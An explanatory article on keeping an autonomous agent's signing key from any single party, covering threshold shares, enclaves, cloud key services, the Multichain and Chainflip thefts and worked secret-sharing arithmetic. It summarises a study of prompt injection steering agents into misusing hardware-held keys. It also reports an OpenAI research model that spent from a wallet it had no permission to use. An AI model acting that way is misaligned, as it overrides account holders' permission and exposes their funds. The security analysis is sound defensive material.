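# Keeping an autonomous agent's signing key out of any single party's hands: threshold key shares, enclaves and multiple providers

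## What an agent's signing key controls and who can end up holding it

An autonomous agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts on somebody's behalf without asking before each step. Some agents pay bills or trade, and others publish posts or software. The bank, blockchain or website at the other end can't inspect the program. It receives a message with a digital signature, and if the signature is valid, the payment goes through. The agent makes its signatures with a signing key, which is a very large secret number. Anybody else who learns that number, or who can make the machine that stores it sign messages, can pay, trade and post as the agent.

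Key custody means deciding where a key is stored and who can access it. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges developed many of the methods. Agents are a new kind of key user because they regularly read text from strangers and often run on machines that belong to someone else.

### What a signature proves

A signing key, which standards and textbooks call the private key, is paired with a public key that the owner can give to anyone so they can verify signatures. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard for digital signatures, describes how the two keys are used. To sign a message, software hashes it into a short digest, then feeds the digest and the private key into the signing algorithm. To check the signature, the recipient computes the digest again from the message and runs a verification algorithm on the digest, the signature and the public key. If someone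 has changed the amount or the payee in transit, the digest will differ and the check will fail. Only a holder of the private key can sign, so the security of the scheme depends on keeping that key secret.

NIST also says that signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence that the claimed signatory made it, and the signatory can't easily deny it later. Ellison and Schneier (2000) had already objected to this idea in *Risks of PKI*. They argued that a signature made with Alice's key proves only that her key was used, and she uses that key through a computer. Malicious code on the computer can sign without her knowledge. Even if she has to approve every signature with a fingerprint, the code can wait for her approval and then sign its own message instead of hers. If the key is outside tamper-resistant hardware, the code can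 copy it the first time it is used. To dispute a signature, Alice then has to prove that she didn't make it.

Ellison and Schneier thought it reasonable for businesses to sign with a computer that does nothing else, stays off the network, and can be physically reached only by approved people. An agent, by contrast, needs the network to do its job, does many things besides signing, and may run with nobody in the room.

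### Why agents make custody harder

Most payment systems still require a person to approve each payment when it is signed. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes how the user checks the items and the total, then approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The agent never sees the card details. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate whole purchases, within limits they set beforehand. Agents that trade or run a treasury already sign without approval for each transaction, because markets can move while the owner is asleep and an agent that had to wait would not be much use.

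The machine an agent runs on can also expose its key. Large language models need more computing power than most owners have at home, so the agent runs on rented servers, and the company that rents them out physically controls the hardware. Its staff, or an intruder in its systems, may be able to read a running program's memory.

Mistakes on a blockchain also tend to be final. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, calls the authority to sign there a "bearer asset" because whoever holds the key controls the money, whereas the owner of an ordinary web service can narrow or revoke an access credential. The survey ranks agents by how much authority they have. From lowest to highest, they are agents that only read data, agents that draft transactions for a human to sign, agents that act within limits enforced by a smart contract (a program that runs on the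 blockchain), agents that sign on their own, and groups of agents that must agree before acting. Custody matters most at the upper end, where no human approves each transaction.

Someone who steals an agent's signing key can impersonate the agent as well as spend its money. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, points out that nobody can hold an agent accountable, trust it with funds or audit it properly if they can't tell it from a copy or an impostor. For a program that anyone can duplicate, the key is often the only thing that distinguishes the original.

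### An agent with a treasury and a 3-of-5 key

Suppose a small organisation lets an agent manage its treasury. The agent pays contributors from a blockchain account, moves money between investments overnight, and publishes a signed notice of every payment on the organisation's website. The founders don't want any one person or company to hold the signing key, so they divide it into five pieces, called shares, each useless alone. Each share goes to a shareholder, meaning a machine and its operator.

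In a t-of-n scheme, the threshold t is how many of the n shares are needed to sign or to rebuild the key. Here t is 3 and n is 5, so any three shareholders can sign for the treasury, but two can't. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) uses the same numbers in a toy example in which any three of five friends can recover a secret, but two who combine their shares learn nothing about it.

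A thief needs t shares, which is three here. Someone who only wants to stop the agent has to disable n − t + 1 shareholders, also three, so that fewer than t remain. With a 4-of-5 key, the thief would need four shares, but two dead machines would freeze the treasury. A 2-of-5 key would keep working until four machines died, but a thief would need only two shares. With five shareholders, the founders can't make theft harder without making the treasury easier to freeze.

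### Three aims that pull apart

The founders want three things from their arrangement: that nobody steals the key, that the key stays usable, and that it signs only acts they intended. One aim can easily fail while the others hold, which the common phrase "keeping the key safe" obscures. If the founders destroy the key, nobody can steal it, but they lose the treasury. If they copy it to ten servers, it will survive the failure of nine, but a thief could steal it from any of the ten.

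The last aim is the hardest to see, because a key that never leaves perfect hardware can still be used to sign away the treasury. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) studied this problem with agents that call on a hardware device to sign. The device never releases the key, but it can't distinguish a request that reflects the owner's wishes from one that an attacker planted in an email the agent read, a trick known as prompt injection. An attacker can therefore use the key without reading it. Over 144 trials with three models that tend to follow planted instructions, 18.1% of the attacks succeeded. When Sambrook and Sovio put a series of checks in front of the device, none did. For the treasury agent, however, this guarantee depends on asking a human wherever the operator has not fixed in advance exactly what the agent may sign.

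An agent's key can also be misused without an attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI research model that paid fees from a test wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were worth almost nothing, but the network accepted the transaction. OpenAI concluded that a model can substitute its judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission (quoted in Protos, *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto*). Splitting a key among five parties doesn't prevent this if all five sign whatever the agent sends them.

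### Where the key can sit

For the treasury agent there are four main options. The table covers theft and outages only, since unintended signatures can happen in every row.

| Where the key sits | Who could take it or sign with it | Who could make it unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's server | The developer, the hosting company, an intruder, or anyone who tricks the agent into revealing it | The developer, the hosting company, or a failed disk with no backup |
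| A cloud key-management service | Whoever controls the cloud account can sign; according to the provider, nobody can copy the key | The account's administrators or the provider |
| One enclave | Anyone who breaks the hardware protection, or who decides what code may run there | The machine's owner, at any time |
| Shares with five shareholders, threshold three | Any three shareholders together, or one party that controls three of their machines | Any three shareholders who refuse or fail |

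Developers' servers hold many agents' keys today. Sambrook and Sovio list plaintext files, environment variables and container memory as the places where keys are kept, and any process the agent can reach can read them. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, a widely deployed agent framework, lost private keys this way in under five minutes after a single malicious email. Vault software doesn't fully solve this problem, because it releases the raw key at the moment of use, and a memory dump can then recover it. Algithami advises that the agent never hold a long-lived key and instead send each request to a separate signer.

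A cloud key-management service is such a signer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps customers' keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines that perform the signing internally. It says that nobody, including its own operators, can view or export a key in readable form. Outside laboratories validate the modules, but customers still have to take some of this on trust. The weaker point is the customer's account, which has exclusive control over who may use the keys it creates. An intruder with an administrator's password can therefore request signatures without extracting the key.

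The same administrator can also shut the agent down by scheduling its key for deletion. AWS immediately blocks all use of the key, then erases it after 7 to 30 days unless the owner cancels. Closing the account also makes its keys inaccessible. An owner who generated the key elsewhere and imported it can restore it from the original, but that requires keeping a second copy, which a thief could steal instead.

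The third option moves the key into an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a process or virtual machine whose memory the hardware protects, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. An attestation is a statement of the enclave's measurement, signed by a key rooted in the hardware maker or the cloud provider. Outsiders can use it to check what the enclave is running before trusting it with a secret. If a key exists only in an enclave, as with the TEE_HEE bot of 2024, the agent's developers cannot obtain it unless the hardware protection fails.

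An enclave can't keep itself running. Suzuki points out that when an agent's key is on a single host, the operator can halt or seize the agent, whether or not it runs in an enclave. Suzuki's own agent, on a test network of the Solana blockchain, has neural-network weights derived mathematically from its private key, so the chain rejects an impostor with different weights. This is a strong defence against substitution, but someone still had to resume the agent from the host twice during its 2.36-day run.

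Of the four options, only splitting the key into shares held by several parties prevents any single operator from taking the key or switching it off. This works only if the shareholders really are separate, because a party that controls three shares effectively controls the key. Brandão and colleagues warn that a threshold alone doesn't make a scheme more secure than an ordinary key on one machine. More machines, and more connections between them, can give an attacker more targets. Algithami calls correlated failure the most dangerous kind, where the agent, the rules it must obey and the signing machines all fail together because they depend on the same credentials or deployment.

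### The ethresear.ch discussion

*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a 2025 thread on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, covers much of this for agents. It considers a user who gives an agent a private key and must run the agent on a remote, possibly hostile server. The goal is to keep the assets secure even if an attacker takes over the server, and the opening post sketches four designs.

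- Run the whole agent in an enclave, with the key inside. The post concedes that enclaves have exploitable flaws and may slow the agent down.
- Hide the key inside the agent's code with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but gives up nothing about its insides. The post itself considers this impractical at present, because it needs far too much computation and memory.
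- Run several copies of the agent on different machines, each with one share. The copies agree on an action and then sign jointly, without ever reassembling the key.
- Keep the key on the user's phone or laptop. The server sends each transaction with a SNARK, a short proof that a particular program produced a particular output, and the phone signs only if the proof is valid. For large models such proofs are still very expensive to produce.

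The post calls the design with several copies the more practical approach, and that design is the closest to the treasury agent's 3-of-5 key. But language models can give different answers to the same question, so five honest copies may propose five different trades, and the post doesn't specify the consensus algorithm that would resolve the disagreement. The user also holds the complete key before splitting it, so the user is another party who could have kept a copy.

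One respondent thought all of this was more elaborate than necessary. If the agent already runs on AWS, they wrote, AWS's key-management service can sign on request without showing the agent the key, and the owner can restrict what the agent may do and from where. This is a good option for a small balance, because it costs little and prevents an intruder on the server from taking the key. But it leaves the account's administrators and Amazon able to stop the agent, which the treasury's founders wanted to avoid. The respondent also mentioned AWS Secrets Manager, which returns the stored secret to the program that requests it and so has the same weakness as the vault.

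Other respondents asked why the agent should have a secret key at all. The treasury could belong to a smart-contract wallet that checks the SNARK itself and pays out if the proof is valid, so there would be no phone involved and no key to steal. Another suggestion was to delay the agent's actions and require operators to post a bond, which they would lose if they reported a false result. The most developed version of the argument is that secret keys suit people because nobody can inspect their inner workings, whereas with an algorithm one can prove directly that the right code ran. An enclave would then only have to run the code faithfully, which the respondent considered easier than keeping a secret.

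This is attractive where it applies, and it removes one target. But the enclave's attestation is itself a signature, so the hardware still contains a secret key, and whoever extracts it can forge the proof. A proof of correct execution would also still be valid if the model ran exactly as written on a poisoned email. The recipient also has to be able to check such proofs. A smart contract can, but the readers of the treasury's payment notices expect an ordinary signature under a public key they already know, so the agent still needs a signing key for those notices, and somebody has to hold it.

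## How enough shares come under one party's control

The treasury's founders have split the agent's signing key among five shareholders, any three of whom can sign. A thief who copies three shares can produce any signature the agent could, without needing the other two shareholders to agree or know. In general, a party that controls at least t shares, where t is the number needed to sign, in effect has the whole key.

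A party can control a share without having a copy of it. A hosting company that can log in to three machines and make them take part in a signature doesn't need to read the shares. Anyone with the passwords to those machines has the same control, even if they have never used them. The recipient of a payment can't detect this, because a signature made by a thief with three shares passes the same check as one made by three honest shareholders. A thief can also collect shares over time. One who copies a share in March and two more in June has the three needed to sign, unless the founders renewed the shares in between.

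### Why the threshold is usually more than half

If the founders had chosen a 2-of-5 key, shareholders A and B could sign a notice that the treasury has paid a contributor, while C and D sign a notice that it hasn't. Both notices would be valid under the same public key, and no shareholder would have signed both. This could happen without bad faith if a network fault split the machines into two groups and each group carried on without the other.

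If signing takes t of a key's n shares, with one share per shareholder, two groups with no member in common can each sign whenever 2t ≤ n. If t is more than n/2, any two groups of t shareholders have at least 2t − n members in common. For a 3-of-5 key, they have at least one member in common, and if that shareholder refuses to sign contradictory notices, only one of the notices can go out.

If the one shareholder in the overlap is dishonest, it can sign with both groups. To tolerate up to f dishonest shareholders, designers therefore want an overlap larger than f, or 2t − n > f. They also want the honest shareholders to be able to sign on their own, so n − f ≥ t. Both conditions can hold only if n > 3f. With five shareholders, one of them dishonest, the founders would need a threshold of four. Many large networks set their thresholds near two thirds for this reason. A 100-of-150 key has an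 overlap of at least 50, so it can tolerate 49 dishonest shareholders.

A high threshold makes signing easier to block. With a 100-of-150 key, any 51 shareholders (n − t + 1), about a third of the total, can stop it. The cross-chain exchange Chainflip has a key of this size. Trail of Bits, a security firm that audited Chainflip's software, listed "A malicious minority can ruin liveness" (the ability to keep operating) as a medium-severity finding. It gave the same rating to a flaw that let anyone crash the Chainflip engine, the program its shareholders run. An attacker who used that flaw to crash enough machines could block signing without recruiting 51 shareholders.

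### What splitting buys and what a common flaw takes back

Suppose that over some period an attacker gets into each machine with probability p = 5%, and that success at one machine makes success at another no more likely. The 5% is an invented figure, but it will do for comparing arrangements. The probability that the attacker gets into at least t of n machines follows the binomial formula:

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k = t, t + 1, …, n

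C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines out of n, p^k is the probability that the attacker gets into all k of them, and the last factor is the probability that the attacker gets into none of the others.

If the founders put a full copy of the key on each of the five machines, an attacker needs to break into only one to steal it. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%, more than four times the 5% risk with a single machine. With a 3-of-5 split, the attacker must break into at least three machines. The probability is 0.113% for exactly three (10 × 0.05³ × 0.95²), 0.003% for exactly four and almost zero for all five. The total is 0.12%, about a two-hundredth of the risk with five copies.

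These figures assume that the machines are compromised independently. If there is also a probability c = 1% that a flaw common to all five machines gives the attacker every share at once, the total risk is c + (1 − c)P, or 1.1%. That is almost ten times the risk without the common flaw. The table repeats the calculation for every threshold. Its last column assumes that each machine is out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others.

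| Threshold | Theft, machines independent | Theft, with a 1% common flaw | Too few machines running to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 (five full copies) | 22.6% | 23.4% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 22.6% |

With the common flaw included, going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 lowers the risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%, and the treasury is then frozen 2.3% of the time. Without the common flaw, the risk falls by a factor of almost forty, as the first column of percentages shows. If the founders keep 3-of-5 and halve the chance of a break-in at each machine, the total risk also falls only to about 1.0%, whereas halving the chance of the common flaw lowers it to 0.6%. A common flaw with a probability of little more than one in a thousand is enough to double the risk of a 3-of-5 key.

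The same formula gives the increase in risk after a share is stolen. One share is harmless by itself, but the thief now needs only two of the remaining four machines. The probability of getting them is 1.4%, twelve times the original risk. After two thefts, the probability of getting the last share needed is 14%. The founders should therefore treat one stolen share as a reason to renew the others, even though no money has moved.

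### How many shares one provider may hold

The founders rent their machines from cloud providers, and a provider can open or switch off every machine in its data centres. Each provider is thus a failure domain, a set of shareholders that one event can compromise or disable together. Call the number of shares at the largest provider m. Two conditions follow from the definition of the threshold:

- The largest provider can't sign alone if m ≤ t − 1.
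- The agent can still sign after losing the largest provider if n − m ≥ t.

Any arrangement that meets both conditions for the largest provider also meets them for the smaller ones. For a 3-of-5 key, each condition limits m to at most two.

With two providers, no choice of t, n and m meets both conditions. If the agent can still sign after losing provider A, provider B's shares must be enough to sign. B could then sign alone even while A is running, which breaks the first condition. If a founder adds a second cloud company as a spare that can keep the agent running on its own, that company can also steal the treasury.

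Three providers are enough to keep each one below the three-share threshold and still allow signing if any one is lost. If the founders split the five shares 2/2/1, no provider holds more than two. Losing a provider with two shares leaves exactly three, and losing the provider with one leaves four.

Any two providers in this layout can sign if they collude, since they have three or four shares between them. The founders can't fix this by moving shares around, because if the agent is to survive the loss of any one of three providers, the other two must be able to sign. In general, to resist c colluding providers and survive the loss of d providers, the founders need at least c + d + 1 providers. Otherwise, at most c providers would remain after d losses, and they would have to be able to sign. One share per provider with a threshold of c + 1 achieves this minimum. Four providers with one share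 each of a 3-of-4 key can resist any two colluders and survive one loss, and five with one share each of a 3-of-5 key can resist any two colluders and survive two losses.

The 2/2/1 layout is also less secure than it looks against an ordinary thief. Someone who takes over one of the larger accounts has two shares and needs one more from the three remaining machines. At 5% per machine, the chance of getting it is the 14% given above.

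### Multichain: every share in one account

Multichain was a bridge, a service that locks a user's tokens on one blockchain and issues equivalent tokens on another. It split the signing keys for the locked funds among a network of nodes, which was supposed to prevent any single party from moving the funds. But all the nodes' servers ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, according to a statement the team published on 14 July 2023. The team reported that Chinese police had taken Zhaojun from his home on 21 May, along with his computers, phones and hardware wallets. When the team contacted the node operators, it learned that they could no longer access the servers.

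In early July somebody moved about $125 million of users' assets from Multichain's addresses to unknown ones. The team wrote that Zhaojun's sister then transferred some of the remaining assets to addresses she controlled, to preserve them, and that the police detained her too. Multichain shut down, and the team did not publicly establish who had taken the $125 million.

Multichain's choice of threshold hardly mattered, because every share was at one provider and under one account. That makes m equal to n, so both conditions fail for any t. Anyone who could log in had enough shares to reconstruct the key, and while nobody on the team could log in, the team could not maintain the service or protect the funds. The account's owner could revoke every operator's access, so the operators were not independent even though they looked like separate parties. The treasury would have the same weakness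 if its founders asked five friends to run a shareholder each but paid for all five servers from one account.

### Chainflip: one flaw, at least a hundred shares

Chainflip's key shares were much better distributed. The exchange keeps assets in vaults and lets users swap them between blockchains. According to The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026), 150 validators hold shares of the signing key. Each signature requires 100 of them, and the network replaces the key every three days. On 21 November 2026, an outsider still managed to empty the Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults using valid signatures.

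Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days later, gives the company's account of how this happened. On 20 November at 11:00 UTC, the attacker registered as a new validator with the minimum stake of 20,500 FLIP (Chainflip's own token), worth roughly $10,000 before the theft. The account never joined the 150 existing validators, but a candidate must be able to connect to them before it can join, so their machines accepted its connections from 11:07. All of them ran the same third-party networking library, which had a memory-safety flaw, a bug that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Chainflip's investigation indicates that the attacker used the flaw to run code on validator machines and copy the shares stored there. The company says it has yet to confirm some of these steps.

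The first theft came at 06:41 the next morning, less than twenty hours after the validators began accepting the connections. Chainflip had last replaced the key on the evening of 18 November, so all the shares the attacker collected belonged to the same key, and the next scheduled replacement was more than half a day away. Replacing the key every three days protects against an attacker who compromises one machine a week, but it did not stop this attacker, who could use the same method on a hundred machines overnight.

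If all the validators holding shares of a 100-of-150 key run the same program, the risk of theft depends on the chance of one exploitable bug in software that reads messages from strangers. Adding another 150 validators with the same library wouldn't change that chance. The key would be much harder to steal if each break-in were independent. With a 5% chance of compromising each validator, the binomial formula puts the probability of compromising at least 100 at around 10⁻⁹¹. Even with a 50% chance, it is about 3 in 100,000.

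One clue that the validators hadn't signed the thief's withdrawal was its number. Each withdrawal from the Ethereum vault carries a number that the vault accepts only once, and Chainflip's software assigns these numbers in order. The count stood at around 315,000, but the thief's withdrawal carried a 39-digit number. The Block reported that the data firm Bitquery found the withdrawal's signature was the only one of 299,677 since 2023 to break the sequence. The unusual number could help only to detect the theft, since requiring the next number in order wouldn't have prevented it. Anyone with the key could have signed that number too.

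An automated monitor posted a warning about Chainflip's Bitcoin vault to an internal channel at 06:49, eight minutes after the theft. The team was still evaluating the monitor, which had raised false alarms before, and hadn't set it up to wake anyone. The Ethereum theft followed 22 minutes after the warning. A team member raised the alarm at 07:41, and new keys were active by 08:22. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, a blog post retelling the incident, calls the 52 minutes between the warning and the human alarm the most expensive part of the affair. That description fits the Ethereum vault, but most of the bitcoin was gone before the monitor posted its warning.

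Replacing the keys didn't end the theft. According to Onchain Diary's timeline, the attacker used the old key to take the remaining 10.48 bitcoin at 11:24, three hours after the replacement. A bitcoin address is tied to its key, so a new key protects only coins that have been moved to a new address, and these coins were still at an old one. A party that has once held enough shares to reconstruct a key keeps control of anything still tied to the old public key, so the owner has to move it to a new key before that party uses the old one.

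This last transfer is also one reason press figures for the loss differ. The first reports counted only the $4.86 million taken from the Ethereum vault. A day later The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) added the first bitcoin theft, worth about $7.1 million, but treated the transfer of 10.48 bitcoin as a rescue by Chainflip, whose own report lists it as stolen. The full loss was 133.34 bitcoin, 520.22 ether and about $4 million in the stablecoins USDC and USDT. This was nearly everything in the vaults, worth about $12.6 million at that morning's prices.

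### What different software would buy

Shareholders can reduce the risk from a shared software flaw by running different programs. If each of the treasury's five machines still has a 5% chance of a break-in, and each program has its own 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every machine running it, the risk of theft is 1.1% when all five machines run the same program. The risk falls to 0.44% with three independently written programs, split 2/2/1 across the machines, and to 0.19% with five. Without shared flaws, it would be 0.12%.

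Using different programs is expensive, because somebody has to write and maintain several that can all take part in the same joint signature. A small organisation is unlikely to pay for three, let alone five. Programs that look independent can also share parts. The flaw at Chainflip was in a networking library that the company hadn't written, and a second team building its own validator program might well have chosen the same library. If it had, the founders would be back near 1.1% while believing they had 0.44%.

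An easier measure is to isolate the share from the code that handles outside connections. If a validator's networking library runs as a separate process that can't read the share, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the library needs a second flaw to reach the share. The founders of a five-member treasury can go further by having each member accept connections only from the other four members. This would be harder for Chainflip, which is meant to let unknown participants join.

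### The domains to count

The placement rule applies to every kind of failure domain, with m as the largest number of shares that one event can reach. A layout can pass the rule for cloud accounts and fail it for software, as Chainflip's did. The table below applies the rule to a plausible version of the treasury. The founders have split their five shares 2/2/1 across three cloud providers in three countries. One company operates three of the five machines, four have processors from the same maker, and the engineer who set everything up still has a login on all of them.

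| Failure domain | An event that reaches the whole domain | Most shares in one domain | At most two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | An intruder takes over the login that rents the machines | 2 | Yes |
| Operator | A company that runs machines for several owners turns dishonest or closes | 3 | No |
| Software | An attacker finds a flaw in a program or library that the machines share | 5 | No |
| Hardware maker | An attacker defeats the memory protection in one maker's processors | 4 | No |
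| Jurisdiction | A court orders everyone within its reach to hand over shares or stop | 2 | Yes |
| Administrator | A thief deceives or bribes somebody with passwords to several machines | 5 | No |

The operating company and the engineer can each sign alone. The founders would have missed this if they had counted only providers.

The administrator is the easiest to overlook, because people collect logins while they fix things and seldom give them back. Attackers know this. The theft of $6.34 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026 involved fake recruitment interviews, malicious software and compromised internal AI tools, according to The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026). The founders can fix the problem here with little effort by removing the engineer's login from at least three machines and giving access to those machines to different people, none of whom can log in to more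 than two.

Shared software can defeat the threshold even if nobody steals a share, because shareholders that run the same checks make the same mistakes. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* describes how eleven of fifteen keys signed a withdrawal against tokens that should never have existed. One company involved blamed a bug in shared software. Shareholders also use the same program to make joint signatures, so a flaw in it can affect all of them. THORChain, a cross-chain exchange, kept using an older signing protocol while it waited for a replacement.

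The proof about two providers also applies to hardware makers. If the founders accept enclaves from only two makers, one maker will always have at least three of the five machines, and no threshold will both stop a flaw in that maker's processors from exposing the key and let the agent keep running without that maker. The founders have to find a third maker or decide which risk to accept. If the shares of a 4-of-5 key are split three and two between the makers, a flaw in one maker's processors can't expose enough shares to sign, but withdrawing either maker's machines stops the agent. An attacker who can forge one maker's attestations may also reach every share that depends on them.

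Jurisdictions are harder to count than they appear in the table, because a data centre's owner may also have to obey courts in other countries. If one American company owns three machines in three countries, a single legal order to that company could cover all of them.

Domains also overlap, and an attacker can combine them. In this layout, a thief with one of the larger cloud accounts has two shares and needs to compromise only one machine outside that account that runs a vulnerable program. The founders should therefore list everyone and everything that could make each of the five shareholders sign, then look for pairs of names that together control at least three shares. Every pair of providers will qualify in the 2/2/1 layout, which is unavoidable with three providers, but a pair such as one provider and one former employee is worth removing.

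## Splitting a key into shares and renewing them

Keeping each provider below three of the treasury's five shares helps only if two shares reveal nothing about the key. If the key's digits were cut into five pieces, a thief with two pieces would know two-fifths of the key, and the founders would need all five to sign.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Even the treasury's 3-of-5 rule would take ten locks and six keys per person. Shamir's method instead gives each person a single number no longer than the secret.

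### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola. In general, exactly one polynomial of degree t − 1 or less passes through any t points with different x-coordinates. A dealer, meaning whoever splits the key, picks such a polynomial at random, except that its value at x = 0 has to be the key:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

Shareholder 1 receives f(1), shareholder 2 receives f(2), and so on. All arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than both the key and n, which means dividing each result by the prime and keeping only the remainder.

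Suppose the treasury's key is 42 and the prime is 97. (Real keys often have more than 70 digits.) The threshold is three, so the polynomial has degree two, and the dealer draws the coefficients 17 and 5:

f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² modulo 97

For shareholder 3, this gives 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 41. The five shares are 64, 96, 41, 93 and 58.

Any three shareholders can recover the key by Lagrange interpolation. They multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weight for shareholder i is the product of j/(j − i) over the other participants j, so it depends only on who takes part. Dividing by 8 modulo 97 means finding the number that gives the right remainder when multiplied by 8. For shareholders 1, 3 and 5, the weights are:

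- Shareholder 1: 3/2 × 5/4 = 15/8, which is 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 = 97 + 15.
- Shareholder 3: 1/(−2) × 5/2 = −5/4, which is 23, because 4 × 23 = 92 = 97 − 5.
- Shareholder 5: 1/(−4) × 3/(−2) = 3/8, which is 61, because 8 × 61 = 488 = 5 × 97 + 3.

The sum is 14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58 = 5,377. Dividing by 97 leaves 42, the key.

Suppose a thief has only the shares of shareholders 1 and 3, which are 64 and 41. For every possible key, exactly one polynomial of degree two or less passes through both shares. If the key were 43, for instance, the polynomial would be 43 + 48x + 70x², and shareholder 5 would have 93 instead of 58.

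| Key the thief guesses | Share that shareholder 5 would then have |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43 |
| 42 (the real key) | 58 |
| 43 | 93 |
| 96 | 8 |

The dealer chose the coefficients at random, so the two shares make no guess more likely than any other, however much computing power the thief has. The thief could still test guesses against the agent's public key, which is almost instant with 97 candidates but infeasible with a real key.

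The shareholder numbers need checking too, because a "share" at x = 0 is the key itself. In *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021), Trail of Bits named six code libraries, including those of Binance and THORChain, in which a participant could use a malicious shareholder number to steal other users' keys or crash their machines. A program has to reduce each number modulo the prime before rejecting zeros and duplicates. Otherwise it would accept 97, which is equivalent to 0 in this example.

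Shamir imagined a company whose executives each carry a share on a magnetic card. A machine reads any three cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Whoever controls the machine at that moment can copy the key, so modern systems sign jointly without rebuilding it.

### Checking the dealer

The dealer knows the whole key. If one founder creates the key on a laptop and distributes five shares, that founder can sign alone as long as a copy survives, and the others can't verify that every copy has been deleted.

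A dealer can also distribute inconsistent shares, by mistake or on purpose. If shareholder 3 receives 40 instead of 41, shareholders 1, 3 and 5 will recover 19, while shareholders 1, 2 and 5 will still recover 42. The error may go unnoticed until the treasury has to make a payment.

Verifiable secret sharing lets each recipient check a share on arrival. Paul Feldman's version has the dealer publish a commitment to each coefficient, which is a fixed number g raised to the power of that coefficient: A₀ = g^key, A₁ = g^a₁, A₂ = g^a₂ and so on. At realistic sizes, ordinary computers can't feasibly work back from a commitment to the coefficient. Shareholder i, with share s, checks that

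g^s = A₀ × A₁^i × A₂^(i²) × … × Aₜ₋₁^(iᵗ⁻¹)

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g^f(i), which the shareholder can compute without knowing f.

For the treasury's key, g = 16 and multiplication is modulo 389. Powers of 16 then repeat every 97 steps, which matches the arithmetic of the shares. The dealer publishes the commitments 16⁴² = 25, 16¹⁷ = 370 and 16⁵ = 221. Shareholder 3 computes 16⁴¹ = 269 from the share and 25 × 370³ × 221⁹ = 269 from the commitments, so the share is correct. The wrong share, 40, would have given 187.

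The first commitment, g^key, reveals something about the key. With many signature schemes it reveals nothing new, because g^key is already the public key. A related method by Torben Pedersen hides this information too.

### Creating the key without a dealer

Feldman's check shows that the dealer was consistent, but the dealer still knows the key. Distributed key generation removes the dealer by having every shareholder act as one and adding up the results. Pedersen's protocol, the best-known version, works as follows:

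1. Each shareholder picks a random polynomial of degree t − 1 and broadcasts commitments to its coefficients.
2. Each shareholder privately sends every other shareholder the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number.
3. Recipients run Feldman's check and publicly complain about any value that fails. The accused must then publish the value, and the others exclude anyone whose published value also fails.
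4. Each shareholder adds up the values received from the remaining participants, including its own. The total is its share.

The shares lie on the sum of all the polynomials, and the key is that sum's value at zero. If the five founders' machines drew 12, 80, 35, 61 and 48 as their polynomials' values at zero, the total would be 236, so the key would be 42 modulo 97. No machine ever calculates that total. Multiplying the commitments to the five numbers gives the public key. One honest machine with a good random number is enough to make the key unpredictable to the other four, as long as they can't choose their numbers after seeing its commitment.

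A dishonest participant can try to make the key unusable by choosing a polynomial of too high a degree. With degree five, rebuilding or using the key would take six shares, and the treasury has only five. Every share would still pass Feldman's check. Trail of Bits noticed the problem while auditing Chainflip, whose software already rejected such polynomials. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) covers ten other implementations that didn't, including the reference code for FROST, a widely used joint-signing protocol. Software can prevent this by counting each participant's commitments and stopping unless there are exactly t. The founders should also sign a test message with several different trios before moving any money to the new address.

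Participants can also try to influence which key is generated. In *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007) showed that a few dishonest participants in Pedersen's protocol can make some keys more likely than others. They offered a protocol without this flaw, but it requires more communication. They also proved that Pedersen's original is good enough for threshold Schnorr signatures, which include FROST, so the founders need not avoid it because of a slight bias alone.

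Colluders do much more damage if they can choose the key. Baird's *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* describes how participants who wait for everyone else's commitments can pick theirs to cancel the honest contributions, leaving a key they already know. They have to vouch for each other's invalid shares, so attacking a t-of-n key takes n − t + 2 colluders, and a higher threshold makes the attack easier. A 3-of-5 key takes four colluders, who could sign anyway, but a 4-of-5 key takes only three, one fewer than the threshold, and a 100-of-150 key only 52. To prevent the attack, everyone publishes a hash of their commitments in an extra round at the start, before anyone reveals the commitments themselves.

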